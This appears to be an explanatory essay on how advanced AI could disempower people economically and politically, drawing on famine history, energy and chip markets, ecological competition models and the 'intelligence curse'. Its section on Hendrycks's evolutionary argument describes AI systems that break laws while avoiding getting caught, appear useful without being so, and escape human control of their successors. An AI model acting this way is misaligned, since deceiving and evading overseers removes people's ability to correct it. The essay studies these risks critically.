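Caretakers might not benefit from keeping their jobs, because office workers who lost theirs would compete for the remaining work. In Korinek and Suh's model, this competition lowers wages while there are still tasks that only people can do. How far wages fell would depend on how many former office workers could do the remaining jobs and how soon robots could do them too.

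Myerson also expects people to invest less in education if employers pay less for human intelligence. Employers have a reason to prefer machines, since an employee who learns a valuable skill can demand higher pay or leave. Myerson therefore suggests taxing AI to subsidize education. The subsidy would help people keep the skills that give them leverage, but would raise their wages only in work that machines couldn't do more cheaply.

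## Being outbid for land, energy and food

Whether a wage is enough to live on depends on how much necessities cost. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people could no longer afford necessities even while the economy produced more overall. This could happen through ordinary sales at market prices, without anyone's income falling.

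### How rising prices push people out

Suppose a town's power station produces 100 units of electricity a year. The town's households spend $1,000 a year on power, so they buy all of it at $10 a unit. Then an AI company arrives that can earn far more from a unit of power than a household can pay. If the station can't expand, the price rises until the combined spending of the company and the households buys exactly 100 units. The table assumes the households keep spending $1,000 a year.

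| Company's spending | Units produced | Price per unit | Units the households get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $10 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $20 | 50 |
| $9,000 | 100 | $100 | 10 |
| $9,000 | 1,000 | $10 | 100 |

If the supply is S, the households spend H and the company spends A, the households get

S × H / (H + A)

Households get the same share of the power supply as their share of the town's spending. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute. Having a tenth of the spending does no harm if supply has grown tenfold, as in the last row, but it could be fatal if supply is fixed.

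Real households would cut other spending to pay for electricity, so they would get more of it than the table shows and less of everything else. People on fixed incomes would be priced out first because, unlike people who owned shares in the company, they couldn't raise their bids.

### A field that could hold servers

Suppose a family grows $500 worth of food a year on a field, just enough to feed itself. A company could make $5,000 a year by putting servers on the same field. This example ignores the cost of seed and tools.

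If the family rents the field, it could pay at most $500 in rent, and even that would leave it with nothing to eat. When the lease ends, the company offers $4,000 and the landlord accepts. The family loses its food supply and receives none of the money.

If the family owns the field, it collects the $4,000 itself and can buy $500 worth of food with $3,500 left over. In both cases the family needs the same amount of food and the field stops producing it, so whether the family goes hungry or grows rich depends on who owns the land.

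If many landowners do this, food becomes scarcer and its price rises. Once the price has risen tenfold, growing food pays as well as housing servers, so owners have no reason to convert more fields. This protects some farmland, but only at a price that many people can't pay. A year's food for the family would now cost $5,000. A family that owned a field could go back to farming it and eat the crop, but a family with no land and a wage of $2,000 a year could buy only two-fifths of the food it needed.

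Ownership protects people only if they keep the land or sell it for what it is worth in its new use. A price of $10,000 would be generous for a field that earns $500 a year as farmland, but it equals only two and a half years of rent from the servers.

### Sen's theory of famine

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) based his theory of famine on the difference between needing food and being able to obtain it. People can starve even where there is enough food for everyone.

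In Sen's theory, what people can have depends on their entitlements, the ways of getting things that their society accepts as legitimate. People can grow food, buy it, work for it, inherit it or claim it from the state. A person's exchange entitlement is all the combinations of goods they could get in exchange for what they own, including their ability to work. If none of these combinations contains enough food, they starve unless someone gives them charity.

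This set can shrink when a failed harvest raises the price of food, when a person loses their job, or when their wage lags behind prices. Sen also lists the case that matters most here, in which other groups become richer and buy more food, which raises the price even though the supply hasn't changed.

Whether people can afford food also depends on how they are paid. Sen compares a farm laborer who earns a fixed money wage with a sharecropper who keeps part of the crop. The laborer's income is normally safer, but when food prices soar it may buy very little, while the sharecropper can eat the crop. Sen argues that rich countries avoid famine because the unemployed can claim benefits, not because people are rich on average. If machines took over most work, far more people would depend on such benefits.

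### The Bengal famine of 1943

Sen's best-known example is the 1943 famine that killed two to three million people in Bengal, then part of British India. *Professor Sen's version*, a critical essay, cites Sen's main figure, that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Sen blamed wartime inflation. Some groups earned more and ate more, and the rest couldn't afford what was left.

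In Calcutta, the price of rice rose from 10 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in November 1942 to 20 rupees five months later. Its black market price later reached 40 rupees, and in parts of eastern Bengal people paid 80. At 40 rupees, a laborer on an unchanged wage could buy a quarter as much rice as before the crisis.

These prices come from *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010) by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who argues that Bengal really was short of food. Even a normal harvest provided less than 2,000 calories a day per adult man. In 1942 a cyclone struck the coast, and Japan's conquest of Burma cut off imports. In February 1943, a Bengal minister put the year's rice production at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million.

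Officials in London and Delhi insisted that Bengal had enough rice and that merchants and farmers were hoarding it. The provincial government therefore sent out about thirty thousand temporary workers in June to search the countryside, and 2,850 officers in August to search Calcutta and neighboring Howrah. They found almost no surplus. Ó Gráda adds that prices should have fallen further after the next harvest if speculators had been holding large stocks.

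Sen defended his work in The New York Review and called one critic's statement about his production data "blatantly false". But the failed searches make it unlikely that Bengal had plenty of rice.

But a shortage alone doesn't explain who starved. The authorities prioritized Calcutta, where up to a million people worked in war production, and seized rice from mills and warehouses to feed them. They also took or destroyed boats that an invading army might use, which left many fishermen and boatmen without a living. Sen's theory fits this pattern whether or not the harvest failed, because a shortage also starves people by making food unaffordable.

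Bengal is weaker evidence that rich buyers can cause a famine on their own, because governments impeded shipments of food to it. In June 1943, rice in Sind, on the other side of India, cost about a fifth of what it cost in one Bengali market, so traders had a strong incentive to ship it east. But Bihar, next to Bengal, banned food exports, and Britain's war cabinet refused to divert enough ships. Officials had planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

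### The Highland Clearances

The Highland Clearances in Scotland are the closest historical match to the example of the rented field. From the late 18th century, landlords removed thousands of families from inland valleys to make room for sheep. Wool and mutton sold well, and a large sheep farm needed only a few shepherds, so sheep farmers could often pay at least double the rent those families paid.

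The families had believed they had a hereditary right to live on their clan's land in return for loyalty and military service, but Scottish courts recognized no such right. The chief was the legal owner, and most families held their plots from year to year or for as long as the landlord pleased. To evict them, a landlord had to give notice and get a removal order from the local court, which was rarely difficult.

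The largest clearances were on the Sutherland estate in the far north, where historians estimate that the owners moved 6,000 to 10,000 people from the interior to the coast between 1807 and 1821. In 1814 Patrick Sellar, who worked for the estate and was about to take over the land as a sheep farmer, had houses in the valley of Strathnaver pulled down and burned so that people couldn't return. Prosecutors charged him with arson and causing deaths, but a jury acquitted him in 1816. Earlier, when people in Ross-shire tried to drive the sheep out in 1792, the government sent soldiers to stop them.

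The price of wool gave landlords a motive, but they needed the law, and sometimes force, to act on it, just as the owner of the village well needed the police to protect the fence.

For a time, landlords on the coasts and islands still needed their tenants' labor. They earned large sums from kelp, an ash made by burning seaweed, and many gave families plots too small to live on so that the families would have to work at making it. Landlords also supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the Napoleonic Wars the price of kelp collapsed, and landlords who had tried to keep their tenants began paying for them to leave. Between 1848 and 1851, John Gordon of Cluny shipped more than 2,000 people from his Hebridean islands to Canada, some by force.

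Most people cleared from the land didn't starve. The Highland population kept growing until about the 1840s, and many of those who left found work in Lowland factories or land overseas. People displaced by full automation would have no such factory jobs to go to. Highlanders who stayed on small plots came to depend on potatoes, and when blight destroyed the crop in 1846 they needed food relief. Parliament didn't give Highland smallholders secure tenure and fair rents until 1886, after years of protest and rent strikes.

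### Data centers and electricity bills

AI companies already compete with households for electricity. PJM runs the power grid and wholesale market for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Besides electricity, it buys capacity, which is a power plant owner's promise that the plant will be available in a given future year, and customers pay for this through their bills. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports the prices from PJM's capacity auctions.

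| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the price cap) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the price cap) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at the price cap) |

PJM's latest capacity auction, in July 2026, cost $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of this to data centers, and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

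Supply has barely responded. The monitor recalculated the 2026/27 auction without the large new users, most of them data centers, and found that these users had raised the total cost by 82.1% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. PJM (2026) reports that the July auction secured 525 megawatts from new or upgraded plants and fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target. Most of the extra money therefore goes to the owners of existing power plants, who benefit as the landlord of the field does.

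Data centers caused only part of the increase. By the monitor's figures, they raised the cost of the 2025/26 auction by 174.3%, which implies that the price would have been roughly $100 without them, still more than three times the previous year's price. PJM had also changed how it rated the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity it could count.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM's auction design and modeling for a rise of about 20% in the region's power bills. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, though their firm sells a competing model. Data centers also matter less to the total cost of electricity. Wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor covered in August, and data centers accounted for 9% of them (Howland, 2026).

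PJM buys capacity to meet the demand it forecasts, so households can end up paying for capacity to serve data centers that nobody builds. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026, PJM's market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast.

In New Jersey, the average electricity bill rose by between 17% and 20% in 2025. This is hard on poor households, but far smaller than the tenfold rise in the example of the town. Politics has limited the damage. The price cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and the governor of Pennsylvania, and Utility Dive reports the monitor's estimate that it saved $13.1 billion in its first two auctions. Households that couldn't outbid data centers could still vote, which gave governors a reason to protect them. But a cap doesn't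 add to the electricity supply, so if shortages grow, someone will have to decide who goes without power.

### Memory chips

The price of computer memory has risen even more steeply. A basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October 2026, more than double its price a year earlier (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). It was the nineteenth month in a row that the price had set a record. Three companies make nearly all the world's advanced memory, and they now serve AI data centers first.

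TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. Some of that increase could reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory, but shoppers have seen similar increases. In Hong Kong, the price of 16 gigabytes of memory rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

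ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that the average price of specialized AI memory was lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the price of ordinary memory surged. AI demand still caused the surge, because manufacturers had switched production to AI memory, which left less capacity for ordinary memory, and data centers were also buying more ordinary memory for their servers.

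AI didn't start the price rises, however. They began when manufacturers stopped making some older types of memory, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. The shortage then spread to all ordinary DRAM.

Poorer customers have been the first to stop buying. Li (2026), in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*, finds that higher memory costs are weakening mass-market sales and hurting the makers of cheap devices more than premium brands. Few of these buyers will suffer much, because they can keep an old laptop for another year or settle for less memory, but people can't put off eating in the same way.

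### Whether supply can catch up

The main objection is that high prices encourage people to produce more, and that AI itself should make production cheaper. In the town example, the households get all their power back once supply has grown tenfold. If supply grows fast enough, they don't need a larger share of the economy.

How fast supply must grow for the households to keep buying as much as before depends on how much more the company spends than they do. Once it spends far more, supply has to grow at about the difference between the growth rates of the two budgets. If the company's budget grew 25% a year and the households' budget 5%, supply would have to grow about 20% a year.

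Electricity supply can probably grow a great deal, though not quickly. The sun delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, so the physical limit is far away. When the grid operator PJM reopened its application process, developers proposed 811 projects with a total capacity of about 220 gigawatts, well above the 156 gigawatts PJM expected to need at the peak of summer 2026. Many of these projects will fail, and the others will take years. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to a connection agreement, while a data center can be running in two or three. The cost of building a gas plant has also roughly doubled, partly because data centers have increased demand for turbines.

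The objection is even stronger for manufactured goods, because companies can build more factories and automation should lower their costs. But Samsung expects the memory chip shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028. People can put up with a few years of scarce laptops, but a shortage of food or heating that lasted as long could be fatal unless a government stepped in.

Better seeds, greenhouses and cheap energy could let farmers grow more food on less land, so they might not need to outbid other buyers for every field. But growing food would still take some land, water and fertilizer.

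The objection is weakest for well-placed land. Nobody can make more land within an hour of a city center, or more riverside fields with a grid connection. Taller buildings and faster transport help, and server companies may not want the same places as people, since they can build in a desert if it has power. But factories, warehouses and newly rich investors would still compete with ordinary households for good locations. As other goods became cheaper, people would have more money left to bid for land, and rents could absorb much of what they had saved. Homeowners could stay, but tenants might have to move further out to find a home they could afford.

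## Competition for resources between species

One plant or animal species can eliminate another just by using up resources that both need. Unlike a data center that outbids a household for power, the winning species pays no one for what it takes. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition for about a century and have worked out fairly exact conditions for when one species eliminates the other and when both survive.

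### How one species starves out another

Suppose an island has enough food for 100 hares if no rabbits live there, or for 200 rabbits if no hares do. The two species never fight, but they eat some of the same plants. Ecologists describe this with the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, in which N₁ is the number of hares and N₂ the number of rabbits:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

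The left side is how fast each population grows or shrinks. Each r is the rate at which a species multiplies when food is plentiful. Each K is the number of animals of one species that the island can support when the other is absent, so K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 200. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the harm one more rabbit does to the hares, relative to the harm one more hare would do. If it is 0.4, ten more rabbits leave the hares as short of food as four more hares would. Similarly, α₂₁ measures the effect of a hare on the rabbits.

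If a few hares land on an island already full of rabbits, the 200 rabbits use as much of the hares' food as α₁₂ × 200 hares would. The hares multiply if that number is less than 100, the number of hares the island can support, and die out if it is more. In general, hares can establish themselves among rabbits if α₁₂K₂ < K₁, and rabbits can establish themselves among hares if α₂₁K₁ < K₂. If both conditions hold, the species coexist. If only one holds, the species that can establish itself eliminates the other. If neither holds, whichever species has a large enough head start keeps the other out.

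The table shows where the numbers settle if the two coefficients are equal.

| Competition coefficient | Hares | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 188 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 200 |

In the last row, each rabbit harms the hares less than another hare would, but there are so many rabbits that the hares die out anyway. In the row above, the hares survive at less than a quarter of their original numbers, so coexistence can still be a disaster for the weaker side.

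The conditions don't include the rates of multiplication, r₁ and r₂, so on a full island a species that breeds slowly can beat one that breeds fast. In an expanding economy, by contrast, a fast-growing owner can overtake everyone else.

### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause complained that people had discussed Darwin's phrase at length but had hardly tried to find out what it meant in practice. He grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes of liquid containing bacteria and yeast. When grown alone, each species multiplied until its population stabilized.

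Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* summarizes Gause's experiments growing *Paramecium* species together. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, since both fed mainly on floating bacteria. It survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. The first result is an example of competitive exclusion, in which one species eliminates another that lives on the same limiting resource.

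Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but was worse at tolerating the waste that built up in the tubes. The advantage therefore went to *P. caudatum* when the outcome depended on eating quickly and to *P. aurelia* when it depended on resisting waste.

### Tilman's rule

The Lotka-Volterra coefficients describe how strongly species compete, but measuring them usually requires putting the species together. The ecologist David Tilman found a way to predict the winner by growing each species separately. If several species depend on one limiting resource, the species that can survive on the lowest level of it wins.

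Suppose a species grows at a rate of uR/(R + k), where R is the amount of the resource available, u is the fastest the species can grow and k is the amount at which it grows half that fast. It dies at a rate of m. The population holds steady when growth equals deaths:

uR/(R + k) = m, which gives R* = mk/(u − m)

The population grows and uses more of the resource when the resource level is above R*, and shrinks when the level is below it. A species living alone therefore pulls the resource down to its own R* and keeps it there.

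Suppose two species both have u = 1 and k = 1, but the first has a death rate of 0.2 and the second has a death rate of 0.1. The first needs a resource level of 0.25 to maintain its numbers, while the second needs only 0.11 and keeps multiplying until the resource falls to that level. The first species then reproduces at a rate of 0.1 but still dies at a rate of 0.2, so its numbers halve about every seven units of time.

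A species can also lose because it is adapted to abundant resources. Suppose a third species has the low death rate of 0.1, but with u = 2 and k = 4. When the resource level is 10, it grows at 1.43, compared with 0.91 for a species with u = 1 and k = 1, so it takes the lead early. But its R* is 0.21, and it starves once its competitor reduces the resource below that level.

Tilman tested the rule on diatoms, single-celled algae that need both phosphate and silicate. He measured how each species grew at different levels of each nutrient, then used the measurements to predict the outcome when they grew together. The predictions agreed with the results of 76 long experiments on two freshwater species. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, *Cyclotella* won when silicate limited both, and they coexisted when each ran short of a different nutrient. In experiments with four species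 from Lake Michigan, *Tabellaria* lost to the other three at every ratio of silicate to phosphate, as Tilman had predicted.

When silicate was scarce, *Fragilaria* could invade a settled population of *Tabellaria* but not the other way around, so arriving first did not help. This is strong evidence for the rule, although most tests have used plankton in steady laboratory conditions. Outside the laboratory, seasons, predators and movement can keep a weaker competitor alive.

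### How people displaced other mammals

People have taken over more habitat than any other large animal. One measure is the share of potential plant growth on land that people either harvest or prevent by replacing wild vegetation with something that grows less. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, put this share at 19% for 2020. It was 68% on cropland and 15% on grazing land, and ranged by region from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe. Estimates vary with what researchers count. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an older worldwide figure of about 33% and notes that appropriation on this scale shuts out many other organisms.

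A larger supply of a resource helps a weaker competitor only if the stronger one doesn't take the increase. Matej and colleagues estimate that the world's cropland, because of irrigation and fertilizer, produces about 10% more plant matter than wild vegetation would on the same land. But farmers harvest so much that only about 32% of what wild vegetation would produce is left for other species.

The weight of the world's mammals shows the result. The table gives estimates in millions of tonnes.

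| | Wild land mammals | People and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Recent years | 20 | 1,100 |

The older figures come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The recent figure for wild land mammals comes from the Weizmann Institute of Science, and the recent figure for people and their animals comes from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Wild mammals, including whales and other sea mammals, make up about 5% of total mammal biomass. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

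The figures for wild mammals are uncertain because researchers have total population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and must estimate the rest. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that ten species made up about 85% of that total, and that the method gives populations far above what experts accept. Even 55 million tonnes would be only a twentieth of the weight of people and their animals.

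Competition for habitat explains only part of the decline. Much of the early loss came before farming, and hunting was probably a major cause. The total weight of wild sea mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, largely because of whaling.

Animals that people found useful have multiplied. Cattle now account for 38% of the weight of all mammals. But farmers decide how many cattle to breed and when to kill them, and a useful species can decline quickly when people no longer need it, as horses did after tractors replaced them.

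### Farmers and foragers in Neolithic Europe

Competition between human groups is a closer comparison, since both sides can talk, trade and learn. Around 8,600 years ago, farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began to move into Europe, where people hunted and gathered. The two groups lived near each other for centuries, and in some places for thousands of years, before foraging disappeared as a way of life.

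Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated competition between farmers and foragers with a Lotka-Volterra model and compared the results with DNA from 67 prehistoric people. They estimate that farmers outnumbered foragers by about five to one and that the competition coefficient was about 0.2, which they suggest could mean that the groups had about a fifth of their resources in common.

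This puts the foragers almost exactly on the border between survival and elimination, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. With the study's average estimates, farmers would eliminate foragers through competition alone, but with its most probable values, a few foragers could survive. A competitor that mostly lives on other resources can therefore endanger a group if it is numerous enough. But the study can't show that competition ended foraging, because Tsoupas and colleagues kept only the simulations in which foragers disappeared. Foragers in the model could also disappear by joining the farmers.

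Ancient DNA suggests that the farmers who spread into Europe mostly replaced the foragers there. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, fitted a simulation to 618 ancient genomes and to the speed at which farming spread, about a kilometer a year. In the best-fitting version, only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming each year, and fewer than 3% of matings were between farmers and foragers.

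Still, a good deal of forager ancestry survived. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* reports that the genomes of Neolithic Europeans were about 80% farmer and 20% forager, and that the forager share grew over time. Rare mixing can have a large effect because it accumulates as farmers advance. In earlier simulations, if 5% of contacts led to mixing at each stage, farmers at the far end of the advance could have half their ancestry from foragers.

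The outcome also varied by region. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found between 9% and 20% local forager ancestry in later populations in Romania, and between 9% and 97% in Poland. In the Baltic region, foragers gradually took up farming and were not replaced by incoming farmers, who contributed little or no ancestry, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

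DNA doesn't show whether the foragers who became farmers did so willingly. LaPolice and colleagues point out that competition for resources or economic dependence could have pushed them into it, and archaeologists have found evidence of violence from the period. This is therefore not a clear example of one group displacing another without attacking it. It still suggests that a group whose way of life is failing can best protect itself by joining the one that is growing.

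### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve in a way that puts people at a disadvantage. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Individuals vary. Companies and armies will want different AI systems for different jobs.
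- Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and copy successful rivals.
- Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt systems that work well and drop those that don't.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favor selfish AI systems, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to those that don't. AI generations could also be very short, so selection that takes thousands of years in animals might take far less time.

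*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument, and counts a system as selfish even if it only helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well.

AI systems seem to meet Lewontin's conditions. But so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, and browsers evolved to suit their users. When people choose which variants to keep, selection can look more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Hendrycks replies that a system can spread by merely appearing useful, and that people will have less say once AI systems design their successors. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on people being unable to tell good systems from bad ones, or losing control over which ones spread.

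It is also unclear how much scruples reduce profits. The highest-earning model in Andon Labs' simulated shops was one that the company never caught lying. A reputation for honesty can win customers. Courts can also make crime unprofitable, so selection favors lawbreaking only where enforcement is too weak to do that.

Selfish AI systems would not necessarily eliminate people even if they took over the AI market. Selection among AI systems determines which of them become common, but whether they then displace people depends on how much they take of what people need, just as *P. caudatum* could live with one related species but not another.

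### What the equations leave out

In the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, each species can only harm the other. Trade can benefit both sides, which the equations would represent with negative competition coefficients. But if machines can do the same work for less than a person needs to live on, competition from them pushes wages below that amount, much as the species with the lowest R* in Tilman's theory reduces a shared resource to a level its competitors can't survive on.

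Property law is probably the largest difference between an economy and Gause's test tubes. Any *Paramecium* in the tubes could eat the bacteria, whereas property law stops a competitor from simply using up what people live on. But it did not protect Highland tenants who owned no land, and even a title to land gave many conquered peoples little protection.

Unlike plankton, people can also agree to stop competing, and their governments can set aside reserves or cap their own growth. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* finds that wild sea mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades, after most countries gave up commercial whaling. So a dominant species doesn't have to take everything it can. But whales had no part in the decision, and countries lost little by giving up whaling once other oils had replaced whale oil. Hendrycks accepts that people could prevent the competition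 that drives selection among AI systems, but thinks this would take an unprecedented amount of coordination.

### When different needs are enough

Humans and machines need some different resources, such as food for humans and computer chips for machines. Differences like these can let even close competitors coexist. Burson et al. (2019) grew two species of plankton that were equally good at competing for the same scarce nutrient. Both survived because they used different parts of the light spectrum.

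But needing partly different things isn't always enough. Coexistence theory, a branch of ecology, compares how far two species' needs overlap with how unequal they are as competitors. The greater the inequality, the smaller the overlap has to be. If both coefficients in the Lotka-Volterra equations equal α, the weaker species survives only if

α < K₁/K₂

where K₁ is the number of the weaker species that its surroundings could support alone, and K₂ is the same number for the stronger one.

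| Stronger competitor's advantage (K₂/K₁) | Largest overlap the weaker can survive |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If an automated economy grew to a thousand times the size of the human one, even a very small overlap in the resources they need could therefore be fatal to people. We should not take the figure literally, since people and machines differ from rabbits and hares, and no one has measured α for them. But it counts against the idea that machines will leave people alone because they mostly need different resources.

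The overlap can change, though. If machines expand into deserts or into space, K₂ rises while the average machine takes less of what people need. The harm depends on α₁₂K₂, the total that machines take from people's supplies, which would stay the same if there were a thousand times as many machines and each took a thousandth as much.

Whether the owners of a machine economy would expand onto farmland depends on which resource they run short of. In Tilman's experiments, two species of algae that needed the same two nutrients coexisted when each was short of a different one. If the supply of chips limits the machine economy, its owners have no use for more land or power than the chips require, and they may stop expanding well before they reach farmland. If chips are plentiful and energy is the limit, every field that could hold solar panels has some value to them.

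## Governments that no longer need their people

A government could stop the owners of a machine economy from covering farmland with solar panels, and could tax them to feed everyone else. Property rights, price caps and unemployment benefits all depend on a government that is willing to act for its people. In a democracy, voters can remove a government that is unwilling. But rulers have also needed their people for practical reasons unrelated to elections, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than voting to keep states acting in their people's interests.

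### What rulers need people for

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced many of the rights of European citizens to war. Rulers needed money and recruits for their armies and could rarely get enough of either by force alone, so they had to bargain with the people who could provide them. In return, rulers gave up some of their power to parliaments and courts, and later granted votes and public services.

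Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, partly by collecting levies that no parliament had approved. In 1640 he could no longer afford a war with the Scots and had to call one. Within about a year, Parliament abolished the main levy and made Charles accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years. Few people in England could vote, so Parliament's leverage came mostly from the king's need for money.

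Tilly thought many newer states had skipped this bargain. Their rulers got weapons and money from foreign allies or exports, so they could build strong armies without asking their own people for much.

Most governments today depend on their people for revenue, since they tax wages and what people buy with them. If AI did most of the work, the revenue would come from the companies that owned the AI. A government would then lose little revenue if its citizens were poor, sick or badly educated.

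People's work also gives them leverage over a government they can't vote out. In 1980, striking Polish shipyard workers forced the country's communist government to allow an independent trade union. If machines could run the shipyards, ports and power stations, such a strike would put much less pressure on the government.

Rulers need officials too. Officials can delay an order, leak it or apply it leniently, and those in distant towns know things that the capital doesn't. An AI system could process every tax return and permit application. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a system that stayed under the government's control wouldn't take bribes, build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Citizens might welcome less corruption and faster decisions, but they might also face laws too complex to understand or challenge without an AI system of their own.

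In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, some officials will still be able to refuse orders. But a leader who needs a thousand officials to cooperate is much less constrained than one who needs a million.

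Finally, rulers need soldiers and police, who come from the same population they help control. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the protesters they had orders to shoot, and the Russian tsar fell within days. A government with autonomous weapons wouldn't have to rely on soldiers who might have relatives among the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

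Being needed doesn't protect people if a ruler can force them to work. Slave owners depended heavily on enslaved people, but used violence to stop them from leaving or refusing to work. Poland's government declared martial law sixteen months after the shipyard agreement and later banned the union. So the order in which AI replaces people matters. If machines replaced soldiers and police before other workers, a ruler might be able to take people's taxes and work without offering much in return.

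A government might automate these jobs without wanting to oppress people. Using robot soldiers would spare human lives, and automated offices would cost less. States also compete, so a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fear falling behind countries that replaced them.

### What a ruler gains from schools

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, partly from taxes on citizens' work and the rest from AI companies. Better schools would cost $3 billion a year and eventually make citizens' work 10% more productive, which would raise revenue from taxing that work by 10%. The ruler cares only about money, and the schools would not change what the AI companies pay.

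| Share of revenue from citizens' work | Extra revenue from better schools | Cost of the schools | Ruler's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 billion | $3 billion | +$5 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $3 billion | −$2.5 billion |

If R is total revenue, s is the share that comes from citizens' work, g is the gain in productivity and C is the cost of the schools, the schools pay for themselves when

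s × g × R > C

Even a completely selfish ruler builds the schools at 80%, but at 5% the ruler builds them only out of concern for the children or fear of their parents.

In this example, total revenue stays the same while the share from work falls, so people's work must bring in much less. Suppose instead that their work still brings in $80 billion and AI companies add $1,520 billion. Citizens again supply 5% of the revenue, but spending $3 billion on better schools would still bring in $8 billion. A government loses its financial reason to educate people if the taxable value of their work falls, for instance because machines have pushed down wages, not just because it has become rich from AI.

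People's leverage over a government, by contrast, depends on the share of its revenue that comes from taxing their work. If everyone refused to pay those taxes, a government that relied on them for $80 billion of its $100 billion in revenue would probably collapse, while one that relied on them for $80 billion of $1,600 billion could carry on almost as before. People could therefore lose their leverage over a government while it still profited from educating them.

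### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of these incentives the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more civil wars and less democracy. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people.

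According to this argument, states and companies invest in people largely because they profit from it. States build schools and roads to create productive taxpayers, and companies offer good salaries to attract workers. Once AI does the work, both would earn more by spending on computing power, energy and robots instead. The effect could be worse than the resource curse in oil states, because oil runs out and those states still need people to run the government and the army.

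People may always want humans to do certain jobs, such as teaching, but those jobs would exist only if someone paid for them. Even if every parent wanted a human teacher, parents without wages couldn't pay for one, and the state would no longer profit from doing so.

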